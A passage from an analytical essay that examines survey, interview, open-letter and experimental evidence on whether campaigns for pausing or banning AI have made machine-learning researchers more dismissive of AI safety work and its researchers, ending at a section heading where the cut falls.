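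Part of that 30-point gap may arise because some respondents do not know what their colleagues think. They will tend to choose the middle range, which pulls the average towards 50% whatever the true figure is. But this cannot explain the error on a statement that half the field agrees with, since a guess of 50% would be correct there.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
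| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 31–38% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Anonymous review justifies limits on circulating papers early | 63% | 51% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

If respondents had simply guessed, their average answer on linguistic structure would have been close to the true 50%. They instead predicted a figure at least 12 points too low, so they shared a mistaken belief that their colleagues had lost interest in linguistics.

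Michael and colleagues think such mistakes arise because researchers learn about their field from friends, invited talks and social media, where prominent or controversial people get more attention. Critics may also keep their doubts to themselves. Social psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when many people privately hold an opinion but stay silent because they wrongly think most others reject it, and their silence reinforces that belief.

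Respondents who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. Those who were "completely confident" were off by an average of 21 percentage points, slightly more than those who were "slightly confident".

Mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think could harm safety researchers even if hardly anyone looked down on them. For example, four members of a five-person hiring committee might gladly appoint a candidate who studies loss of control, with only the fifth hostile to the subject. If each of the four believes that the rest of the department finds the subject embarrassing, all four might decide not to put her name forward, and she would lose the job.

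The same kind of mistake could also make the backlash claim seem better supported than it is. People who say researchers have turned against safety are predicting what a profession thinks, often from social media arguments and conversations with friends. Respondents relied on similar impressions when they overestimated support for scaling by 30 points.

The survey shows no error that large on AGI. Researchers' predictions of how their colleagues would answer on whether AGI should be a priority split much as the real answers did, so NLP researchers in 2022 seem to have known that their colleagues were divided. A researcher who took AGI seriously then had little reason to think she was alone. Repeating the survey would show whether that has changed, and whether researchers now underestimate how much their colleagues respect the subject.

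### Two views of AI in Field's survey

Some researchers dismiss concerns about catastrophe, and it matters for the backlash claim whether they do so because they dislike the people who raise them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

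Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those emailed had published at the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the participants in a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. Those percentages fit 86 people rather than 111, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. Comparisons between these groups therefore depend on very few answers.

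Respondents rated how much they agreed with nine statements, which Field had based on objections that AI experts raised in earlier interviews. Seven of the statements relate to how seriously people take the risk.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
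| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Field found that answers tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool were more likely to think the risks were overstated and an off switch would always work, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

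These are groups of beliefs, and the respondents may not divide as neatly. Field linked two beliefs when the correlation between them was at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents could hold some beliefs from each set. For example, a researcher might think of AI as a tool but doubt that anyone could switch it off once hospitals and banks depend on it.

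#### How few knew the basic concepts

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table leaves out two of the machine-learning ideas, which nearly everyone knew.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: checking the work of AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
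| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |
| Empirical risk minimization: choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% | – |
| Markov random fields: a way of representing how variables depend on one another | 41% | – |

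Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure includes only those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term.

The last two rows show that more than 40% of the same experts barely knew two standard ideas from their own field, so it is not surprising that 58% barely knew scalable oversight. AI research is so specialised that a good computer vision researcher can work for years without needing either term.

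Some respondents also evidently agreed with the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what the theory predicts.

### Unfamiliarity, hostility and ordinary disagreement

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

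Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the concept that well, so the 15% is about four people. The group probably also included most of the safety researchers, who know the term from their job and chose that job because they were worried about AI. Field's averages are consistent with seven safety researchers having answered this question, none of whom can have agreed. If all seven were among the 25, four of the other 18 agreed, or 22%. With so few people, chance could explain why that is lower than 41%.

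Even a strong correlation between unfamiliarity and hostility would not show which causes the other, and the same problem arises with the ESPAI respondents who had thought more about the risk. A researcher who finds campaigners ridiculous may refuse to read anything that sounds like them, in which case hostility would cause the unfamiliarity.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. The texts were a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, and a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI. The magazine article, which did not mention AGI or extinction, served as the baseline.

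Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. If lack of information were the whole problem, the reading should have helped. Field's explanation is that people hold coherent worldviews and may become defensive, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that they have not read enough. The experiment could not decide between the two explanations, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a text that takes less than five minutes to read teaches little about a subject.

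The evidence on hostility, at least towards safety work, is better. While 43% of respondents thought that catastrophic risks were overstated, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Even if all of that 17% were sceptical about the risks, at least three in five sceptics (26% of respondents) did not agree that safety work was wasteful. In addition, 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 20% must have thought both this and that the risks were overstated.

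The 14 people in industry were slightly firmer than the safety researchers in rejecting the claim that safety work wastes time. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the phrase "safety work" may have made them think of testing products before release. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that industry researchers see safety work as an obstacle.

Some written comments show irritation. One respondent dismissed the assigned text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to its extrapolation from past trends, arguing that the same reasoning would eventually make transistors impossibly small. A third complained that the United States was restricting AI development while its enemies overtook it. The respondent who mentioned transistors followed the argument and thought it was bad, so that comment shows neither unfamiliarity nor hostility. Researchers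 close to the subject also disagree among themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier companies.

Unfamiliarity is therefore common but explains little of the variation in answers to Field's survey, while contempt for safety work seems to be a minority position even among sceptics. Ordinary disagreement about what AI is and how it will develop fits the results better than either. That conclusion is limited because researchers who despise the whole subject may have ignored Field's email, and because none of the nine statements was about the people who do safety work.

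### Asking about colleagues directly

AI Impacts, Michael and colleagues, and Field did not ask researchers whether they would hire a safety researcher, write a paper with one or review one's work fairly. They also did not ask whether respondents had kept quiet about their own worries for fear of what colleagues would think. Their surveys therefore do not directly measure the second half of the backlash claim, the part about standing.

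Researchers have asked such questions in other professions. In 2012 the psychologists Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers published surveys of about 800 social and personality psychologists, a mostly left-leaning group, on how they treated conservative colleagues. They asked whether a conservative perspective would count against a paper or grant application, whether respondents would be less likely to invite a conservative to a symposium, and whether they would prefer a liberal to an equally qualified conservative for a job. Many respondents admitted they would discriminate to some degree, and conservative psychologists said they feared the consequences of revealing their politics. Respondents also underestimated how many of their colleagues were conservative, much as NLP researchers misjudged opinion in their own field.

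The same approach would work for AI safety with little change.

| Part of standing | Possible question for machine-learning researchers |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Of two equally qualified candidates, would you prefer the one who works on computer vision or the one who works on loss of control? |
| Reviewing | If a paper's methods were sound, would its focus on human extinction lower your score? |
| Co-authorship | Would you worry about your reputation if you wrote a paper with a safety researcher? |
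| Colleagues' opinions | What share of your department would object to hiring a safety researcher? |
| Fear of speaking | In the past year, have you kept quiet at work about a worry concerning AI? |

People asked directly about their prejudices may not admit to them or may not notice them. Inbar and Lammers's respondents were surprisingly frank, but perhaps only because discriminating against conservatives seemed acceptable to them. An experiment avoids this problem by hiding its purpose. In 2012, Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues sent science professors an application for a job as a laboratory manager. The applications were identical except that half of the professors saw a man's name and half saw a woman's. The professors rated the supposed man as more competent and more worth hiring.

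To test the backlash claim, a study that asked professors to compare CVs from a computer vision researcher and a safety researcher would need to add a third, from a safety researcher who had signed a public call for a ban. If professors chose to interview 40% of the computer vision researchers, 40% of the safety researchers who had not signed and 25% of those who had, campaigning would have harmed only the campaigners' chances. If the figures were 40%, 30% and 25%, safety researchers who had never campaigned would also be at a disadvantage.

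That second result would still not show that campaigners were to blame, because professors might have preferred computer vision before anyone called for a pause. The experimenters could test this by giving a random half of the professors a news story about the campaign for a ban before they read the CV. If those professors were less willing to interview the safety researcher who had not signed anything, that would be direct evidence of the spillover that the backlash claim assumes.

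## Interviews, open letters and experiments on advocacy

Without an experiment on how professors treat job applicants, the closest evidence on standing comes from long interviews with researchers and the open letters they sign. Experiments about climate scientists and protest movements also offer some evidence, but nearly all of them tested the general public.

### Interviews before the campaigns began

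In February and March 2022, a year before the pause letter, Vael Gates of Stanford interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field and its risks. According to Gates's website *Interviews*, 92 of them were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and other people recommended the remaining five. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety. But few people replied, and Gates later said this had biased the group towards friendly researchers.

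Gates asked interviewees what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 called the argument valid. Another 40 responded to it but never called it valid. Some doubters expected engineers to solve the problem as a normal part of building AI. Others expected testing to catch it, or pointed out that people have badly aligned goals too. About three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

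These objections were to the argument, not to the people who make it. The same is true of the reasons interviewees gave for not wanting to work on alignment. They had other research priorities, thought their skills were unsuitable, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Worry about their reputation was not a common reason, although some people might not admit to it in an interview. Of the 55 who discussed working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The share among all interviewees is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments.

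Five to six months later, Gates contacted the interviewees again. About half (51%) said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is better evidence than Katja Grace's recollection of friends who came to share her views, but people were reporting their own change of mind to the person who had tried to interest them in the subject, and the answer "lasting effect" doesn't show how large the change was. Still, before anyone had campaigned for a pause, many conference authors listened to an argument about catastrophic risk and remembered it months later.

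### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They wrote the paper for a course, and it was not peer reviewed. They acknowledge that their sample is biased because it leaves out researchers who disliked the letter.

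Almost none of the letter's signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. They were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the concentration of power in a few companies.

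They signed anyway to attract attention from the public and regulators, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. All of them thought that AI was developing too fast, and none would leave it entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), wanted strong regulation of industry that "should not inhibit research". Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want any company to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, who was most worried about extinction, thought that nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4.

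Most of these signatories did not want to shut down laboratories, though a colleague who saw their names under a call for a pause might have concluded that they all did. If signing did make colleagues respect them less, some of the researchers affected actually held views close to those of the third of conference authors who would prefer slower progress.

The interviews do not show whether anyone suffered for signing the letter. Struckman and Kupiec set out to discuss the letter, the state of AI and what signatories hoped would happen next, not how colleagues had reacted. They also finished the interviews within a few months of the letter's publication, too soon for a rejected grant or a failed job application to become apparent.

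### Accounts of ridicule in academia

Field and colleagues heard more about reputation when they interviewed people about automated AI research in August and September 2025. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 took part. Seven had written papers on the topic, eight had links to relevant conference workshops, and the other ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. Many of those contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also paid for the study, so people who take the subject seriously were probably over-represented.

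Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The researchers were divided over "red lines", meaning thresholds that would trigger a drastic response from developers or governments. Some doubted that anyone could define such a threshold precisely and still capture the real danger, or check that companies were respecting it. Others worried that a limit set too early would block useful work. Almost all favoured requiring companies to be more open about what they are doing.

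This resembles the survey results, where concern about risk is more common than support for a halt. The objections were practical, and a researcher can raise all of them and still respect the people who propose red lines.

A few interviewees said that discussing an intelligence explosion could hurt a researcher's reputation. A doctoral student said that people in academia who bring it up risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the idea circulates freely in Silicon Valley. A scientist at a frontier company said that managers there encourage discussion of the subject, but that people in academic settings feel they can't talk about it "or we'll, lose funding or something". The second account is weaker because the scientist was describing academia from outside.

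Two professors described milder reactions. One, who works in China, had raised the idea of an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo and found that people thought it impossible or years away. The other said that scepticism is part of academic culture, where anyone who doesn't criticise an idea seems not to know enough about it. Both described the disagreement that every researcher with an unusual idea faces, and neither mentioned losing a job, a grant or a co-author.

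Four people are too few to show how common stigma is. Field and colleagues did not choose them for being safety researchers, so their experience may differ from that of a doctoral student who tells a hiring committee that she works on loss of control. Their accounts show that some researchers think talking about explosive AI progress is bad for an academic career, and that belief could be enough to keep them quiet.

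The four attributed the scepticism to academic culture and, according to Field and colleagues, to decades of unmet promises about AI. None blamed campaigners. The causes they gave predate the pause letter, so a researcher who calls the intelligence explosion a crackpot idea may already have thought so in 2015.

### What a signature shows

Signing an open letter is riskier than answering an anonymous survey, because employers, reviewers and future colleagues can see who signed. A signature is therefore evidence that the signer either expects little damage to their reputation or thinks the cause is worth the risk.

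On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down now, so the statement is not prohibition advocacy.

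The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day and broke down the first 1,134 signatories.

| Signatories on 28 July 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| All companies, named | 867 |
| All companies, anonymous | 267 |

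The total was still rising, and Fortune (2026) put it at more than 1,200 a day later.

The letter's warning about loss of control carried the names of 867 people at competing companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such concerns are disreputable in the industry. But the risk to them was small. Their own executives had signed, and Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic publicly supported the letter on the day it appeared. An Anthropic employee might even have worried about what colleagues would think if she did not sign. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. Some may have feared for their reputation, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from journalists or strangers online.

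Employees had seemed more worried about punishment two years earlier. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a 2024 letter in which current and former staff asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They feared retaliation from employers, however, and a researcher can risk dismissal even if her colleagues think highly of her.

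The wording of the 2026 statement also let people sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether the time to act had come. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised its organisers for avoiding words such as "pause" and "shutdown" and for not spelling out the threat to human survival.

Some signatories had serious doubts and, like Vardi in 2023, signed a text they only partly agreed with. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

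#### Why the number of signatures cannot measure opinion

The 1,134 signatures can't be converted into a percentage without knowing how many people could have signed. The statement was for employees of frontier AI companies, but it is unclear whom that includes. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so its 191 signatories were less than 0.2% of its staff. If only 5,000 of those employees worked on frontier AI and all the signatories came from that group, the share would be nearly 4%. The list also includes people who are not researchers, such as a recruiter, sales staff, a labour economist and a content producer.

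Even with an exact headcount, the number of signatures would not show what share of researchers agree with a statement, because people who don't sign may still agree with it. Suppose 300 of a company's 2,000 researchers sign. That could happen if 1,800 agreed and one in six of them signed, or if 400 agreed and three-quarters of them signed. The share who agree would be 90% in the first case and 20% in the second.

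Unlike a survey, an open letter records only support, and the number of signatures depends heavily on who circulates it, how long it stays open and which executives sign first. It also depends on who is allowed to sign. Anyone could sign the 2023 pause letter, but only employees of certain companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*. The pause letter's more than 50,000 signatures, over 40 times as many, therefore do not show that its idea was over 40 times as popular.

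The names on the list are more informative than the total, because ESPAI includes too few people from frontier companies and the list shows that several of those companies' most senior scientists would publicly endorse preparing for a slowdown. It doesn't show how many of their colleagues were dismissive.

### The resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon was among the named signatories in July. On 8 September 2026 he publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employers, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and risking human extinction. Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Coxon's thread on X had more than 170 million views within days and that researchers at Anthropic backed his warning. Chivers reports that prominent figures outside the company also backed it, including Paul Christiano, who had written an influential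 paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016.

Some employees took some risk by publicly agreeing with a colleague who had accused their employer of endangering humanity. If the backlash claim were right, we would expect them to have kept their distance from him. Their support makes it implausible that everyone in the field shuns people who speak this way.

But public reactions are a biased sample. Colleagues who thought Coxon was grandstanding had little reason to say so while millions were reading his posts, and those who supported him may already have shared his view. He had also worked at two leading AI companies, and colleagues might treat an academic without such a record less kindly.

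Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, reacted differently. He doubts that AI can improve itself without human direction, and he thinks it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. He feared that Coxon's warning would start an "intensely vocal and moralizing" movement, modelled on climate activism, that demands a complete halt to AI research.

This is the kind of irritation the backlash claim describes, but it is poor evidence that campaigners caused Klainerman's scepticism. He gives technical and philosophical reasons for it, including the slow progress towards creating living cells from simple chemicals and the difficulty of inventing new concepts by optimising a fixed objective. He also directs his complaint about moralising at a movement he expects to see, not at colleagues who study how to control AI.

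### A Harvard audience before and after an event

The first part of the backlash claim is that campaigners make people take the risk less seriously. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared an audience's views before and after an event where one of them spoke. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

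About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. One question was adapted from ESPAI's general extinction question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose from seven ranges of probability, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. People who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their answer.

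| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

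Hearing a prominent advocate of a halt did not make this audience less concerned on average. It is much less clear that machine-learning researchers would respond the same way. People chose to attend knowing the title of the book, so those who found it ridiculous could stay away. Those who came were far more worried beforehand than the researchers surveyed in ESPAI's 2023 wave, whose mean on the original question was 16.2%. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, and Kestin and Soares do not give the fields of those eight.

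The study also had no control group that attended a different talk. After an hour of arguments about extinction, some people may have felt they were expected to give a higher number, even on an anonymous form. Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a response to the second. If people who were unimpressed left early or didn't respond, the reported average rise is too large. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, although the questions and counting method are simple enough for readers to judge.

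The questions were about AI, not the speaker, so the study did not measure whether listeners' respect for Soares changed.

### Whether advocacy harms scientists' credibility

Research on climate scientists comes closer to the question of respect. In a 2017 experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six statements he had supposedly posted online. In the mildest, he only reported a scientific finding. In others, he described the dangers of climate change, discussed possible responses or urged people to act without naming a policy. In the last two, he called for a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear ones.

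Participants found the climate scientist about equally credible whichever statement they read, except that calling for nuclear power lowered his credibility. His advocacy had no detectable effect on trust in climate scientists in general. But only about 200 people read each statement, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of respect.

The different results for coal and nuclear power suggest that what a scientist calls for matters more than whether they call for anything. Another 2017 experiment, by Lindsey Beall and colleagues, supports this. They showed 2,453 American adults a scientist's statements about flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Recommending a solution made the scientist more credible in some cases and less credible in one. If the same holds for AI, a safety researcher who calls for better testing may lose no respect, while one who calls for a ban may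 lose some among people who dislike bans. Most machine-learning researchers could be among them, since most respondents to the AAAI survey opposed a halt.

Unlike the two earlier experiments, a later one found that one scientist's advocacy damages the reputation of others. Floyd Zhang (2023) told a random selection of Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Supporters of Donald Trump who were told this trusted *Nature* much less, were less willing to read its articles on vaccines, and had less trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters barely changed their views.

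This is the closest parallel to the spillover that the backlash claim assumes. People held scientists who had endorsed nobody partly responsible for a journal's decision, but only if the endorsement went against their own side. A machine-learning researcher whose project a ban would stop is in a similar position to those Trump supporters. But few issues divide Americans as strongly as a presidential election, and most people don't know any scientists well enough to tell them apart. By contrast, a machine-learning professor may have worked down the corridor from a safety researcher for years and know that she never signed anything.

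### Radical flanks and moderate groups

Other experiments have tested the opposing claim, that radicals make moderates more popular. Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied the second group's methods and demands but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

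When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, support for the moderate group increased. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison, which made participants identify with them more. Radical demands pursued by ordinary means did not have this effect.

That distinction complicates Holly Elmore's argument that fringe groups help moderates by widening the range of acceptable ideas. A ban on advanced AI is a radical demand, but its supporters have mostly pursued it through letters, books and lawful protests. Simpson and colleagues' evidence suggests that this would do little to make moderate safety researchers more popular, but it gives no sign that asking for a ban would hurt them, at least among the public.

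A later study found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate protest group, disrupted traffic on London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. Exposure to the protests was not randomly assigned, so something else in the news could have affected both awareness and support. The protesters also used disruptive tactics, so the study does not test whether a radical demand alone is enough to increase support for moderates.

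### The missing experiment on scientists' colleagues

In all these studies, members of the public or an audience judged a speaker, a scientist or a movement. None of the experiments asked scientists to assess a colleague's job application, paper or request to collaborate. The public's judgment may be a poor guide to how scientists judge each other, because professors compete with their colleagues for money, students and attention, while someone reading about a fictional climate scientist has nothing to gain or lose from him.

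In a 2021 survey by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, most of the climate researchers who responded supported advocacy by scientists, as did most members of the public in Germany and the United States. This suggests that scientists don't automatically lose respect for colleagues who take a political position, though someone who approves of advocacy in general may still treat a particular advocate badly.

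Machine-learning researchers may be less forgiving because a ban could stop their own work, whereas limits on coal would not stop a climate scientist's research.

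## Whether the before-and-after figures can show an effect of advocacy

Nobody has run an experiment on whether calls for a ban change how machine-learning researchers treat one another, so the best available evidence is the timing of the ESPAI waves. AI Impacts closed its 2022 survey on 3 August, more than seven months before the pause letter, and began the next survey in October 2023, more than six months after the letter. Respondents in both waves answered the same questions about safety research, misunderstandings and the effects of HLMI.

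### Predictions and results

If the letter and the campaigning around it had turned researchers against caution, fewer respondents would probably have wanted a higher priority for safety research in 2023 than in 2022, and fewer would have given catastrophe a substantial probability. More would have attributed people's concerns to misunderstandings. Researchers would also have become more dismissive of work on Stuart Russell's problem, that a capable machine may pursue the wrong goal.

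| Share of respondents who | Predicted change | 2022 | 2023 | Actual change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted safety research to have a higher priority | Fall | 68% | 70% | +2 points | −4 to +8 |
| Blamed misunderstandings at least "to a large extent" | Rise | 59% | 55% | −4 points | −13 to +5 |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | Fall | 48% | 38% | −10 points | −15 to −5 |
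| Thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other AI problems | Rise | 40% | 30% | −10 points | −16 to −4 |

Only the share of researchers who took catastrophe seriously changed in the direction we would expect from a backlash. The share who thought Russell's problem less valuable fell by just as much, which is the opposite of what we would expect.

Answers about the importance of Russell's problem could support arguments for or against a backlash. According to AI Impacts, the share of respondents who placed it among the most important problems in the field fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% a year later. But the share who called it unimportant or not a real problem also fell, from 18% to 14%, while the share who called it "moderately important" rose from 24% to 32%.

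Grace and colleagues do not report how many people answered the misunderstanding question in 2022. In 2023, about a quarter as many people answered it as finished the survey. The interval in the table applies that ratio to the 536 people who finished in 2022 and so assumes about 140 answers. The interval for Russell's problem assumes about 270, because half as many people answered that question in 2023 as finished the survey. The anonymised 2022 answers are public, so anyone can substitute the exact counts.

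### How large a backlash the surveys could have missed

The standard error of a percentage is the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true figure. It equals √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share and n is the number of answers. For the 2022 figure on safety research, 68% of 263 answers, it is √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 263), or 2.9 percentage points. For the 2023 figure, based on 1,329 answers, it is 1.3 points.

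The standard error of the change between the waves is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two waves' standard errors, which is 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimated change, so the true change in support for safety research was probably between a fall of four points and a rise of eight.

An observed change counts as clear evidence if it is at least about twice its standard error. For a survey to find clear evidence four times in five, the true change has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is nearly nine points for safety research. If support had really fallen by six points, comparing the two waves would have given a clear result only about half the time.

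Once the result is known, the confidence interval matters more than the survey's chance of detecting a change. Support rose slightly between the two samples, so if they are otherwise comparable, a true fall of six points is unlikely, even though the survey could easily have missed one. A smaller backlash on this question, with support falling by two or three points, remains possible.

The misunderstanding question is less informative. It had about 140 answers in 2022, so the standard error of the change is 4.6 points, and the share blaming misunderstandings would have had to change by about 13 points to give a good chance of detecting it. If the backlash claim were true of one researcher in twenty, the two waves would probably not show it.

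More respondents in 2023 would hardly have made the estimate of the change more precise. Even if every author in the world had answered the question on safety research that year, the standard error of the change would have fallen only from 3.1 points to 2.9, because the error from the 2022 sample, which can no longer be enlarged, would remain.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall in the share of respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The question had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, so the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, and the fall is more than four times as large. If opinion had not changed, random sampling would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 pairs of surveys.

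### The fall in concern about catastrophe

The one result that supports the backlash claim is weaker evidence because the direct questions about extinction, which many of the same people answered, showed no comparable fall. If campaigners had persuaded researchers that the danger was hype, the answers to both kinds of question should have fallen.

The 2022 result also looks unusual in the longer series. AI Impacts gives the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome as 9% in 2016 and 14% in 2022, and it was 9% again in 2023. Concern therefore returned to its 2016 level, which predates any campaign for a pause. The letter could have caused the fall after 2022, but an explanation should also account for the earlier rise.

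The mean for extremely good outcomes fell too, from 24% to 23%. Respondents in 2023 moved probability mainly to outcomes that were "on balance good" (from 26% to 29%) and "more or less neutral" (from 18% to 21%). A researcher with no opinion of campaigners might make the same adjustment after using ChatGPT for a year and finding it useful but unremarkable.

People who abandoned the 2022 survey could account for much of the change. That year only 559 of the 738 respondents, or 76%, answered the question about HLMI's impact, compared with 97% in 2023. The question came in the third of seven parts, after pages about when HLMI would arrive and whether it would cause explosive technological progress. Someone who considers HLMI science fiction might well have given up before reaching that question.

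| Assumption about the 179 people who did not answer in 2022 | Share of all 738 giving at least 10% | Fall to 38% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| As worried as those who answered | 48% | 10 points |
| Half as likely to give at least 10% | 42% | 4 points |
| None would have given at least 10% | 36% | None (a rise of 2 points) |

The results don't show which row is closest to the truth. The last row is extreme, since some worried people must also have found the questionnaire tedious. But the middle row is believable, and if it is correct, the letter, ChatGPT and everything else combined would account for a fall of only four points.

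Respondents had more reason to finish the survey in 2023, when AI Impacts offered them $50. The opening page of the 2022 questionnaire mentions no payment. In 2023, 95% finished, compared with 73% in 2022. If the money kept bored sceptics answering to the end, the average respondent would look less worried in 2023 even if no researcher had become less worried.

### Why a clear change would not identify its cause

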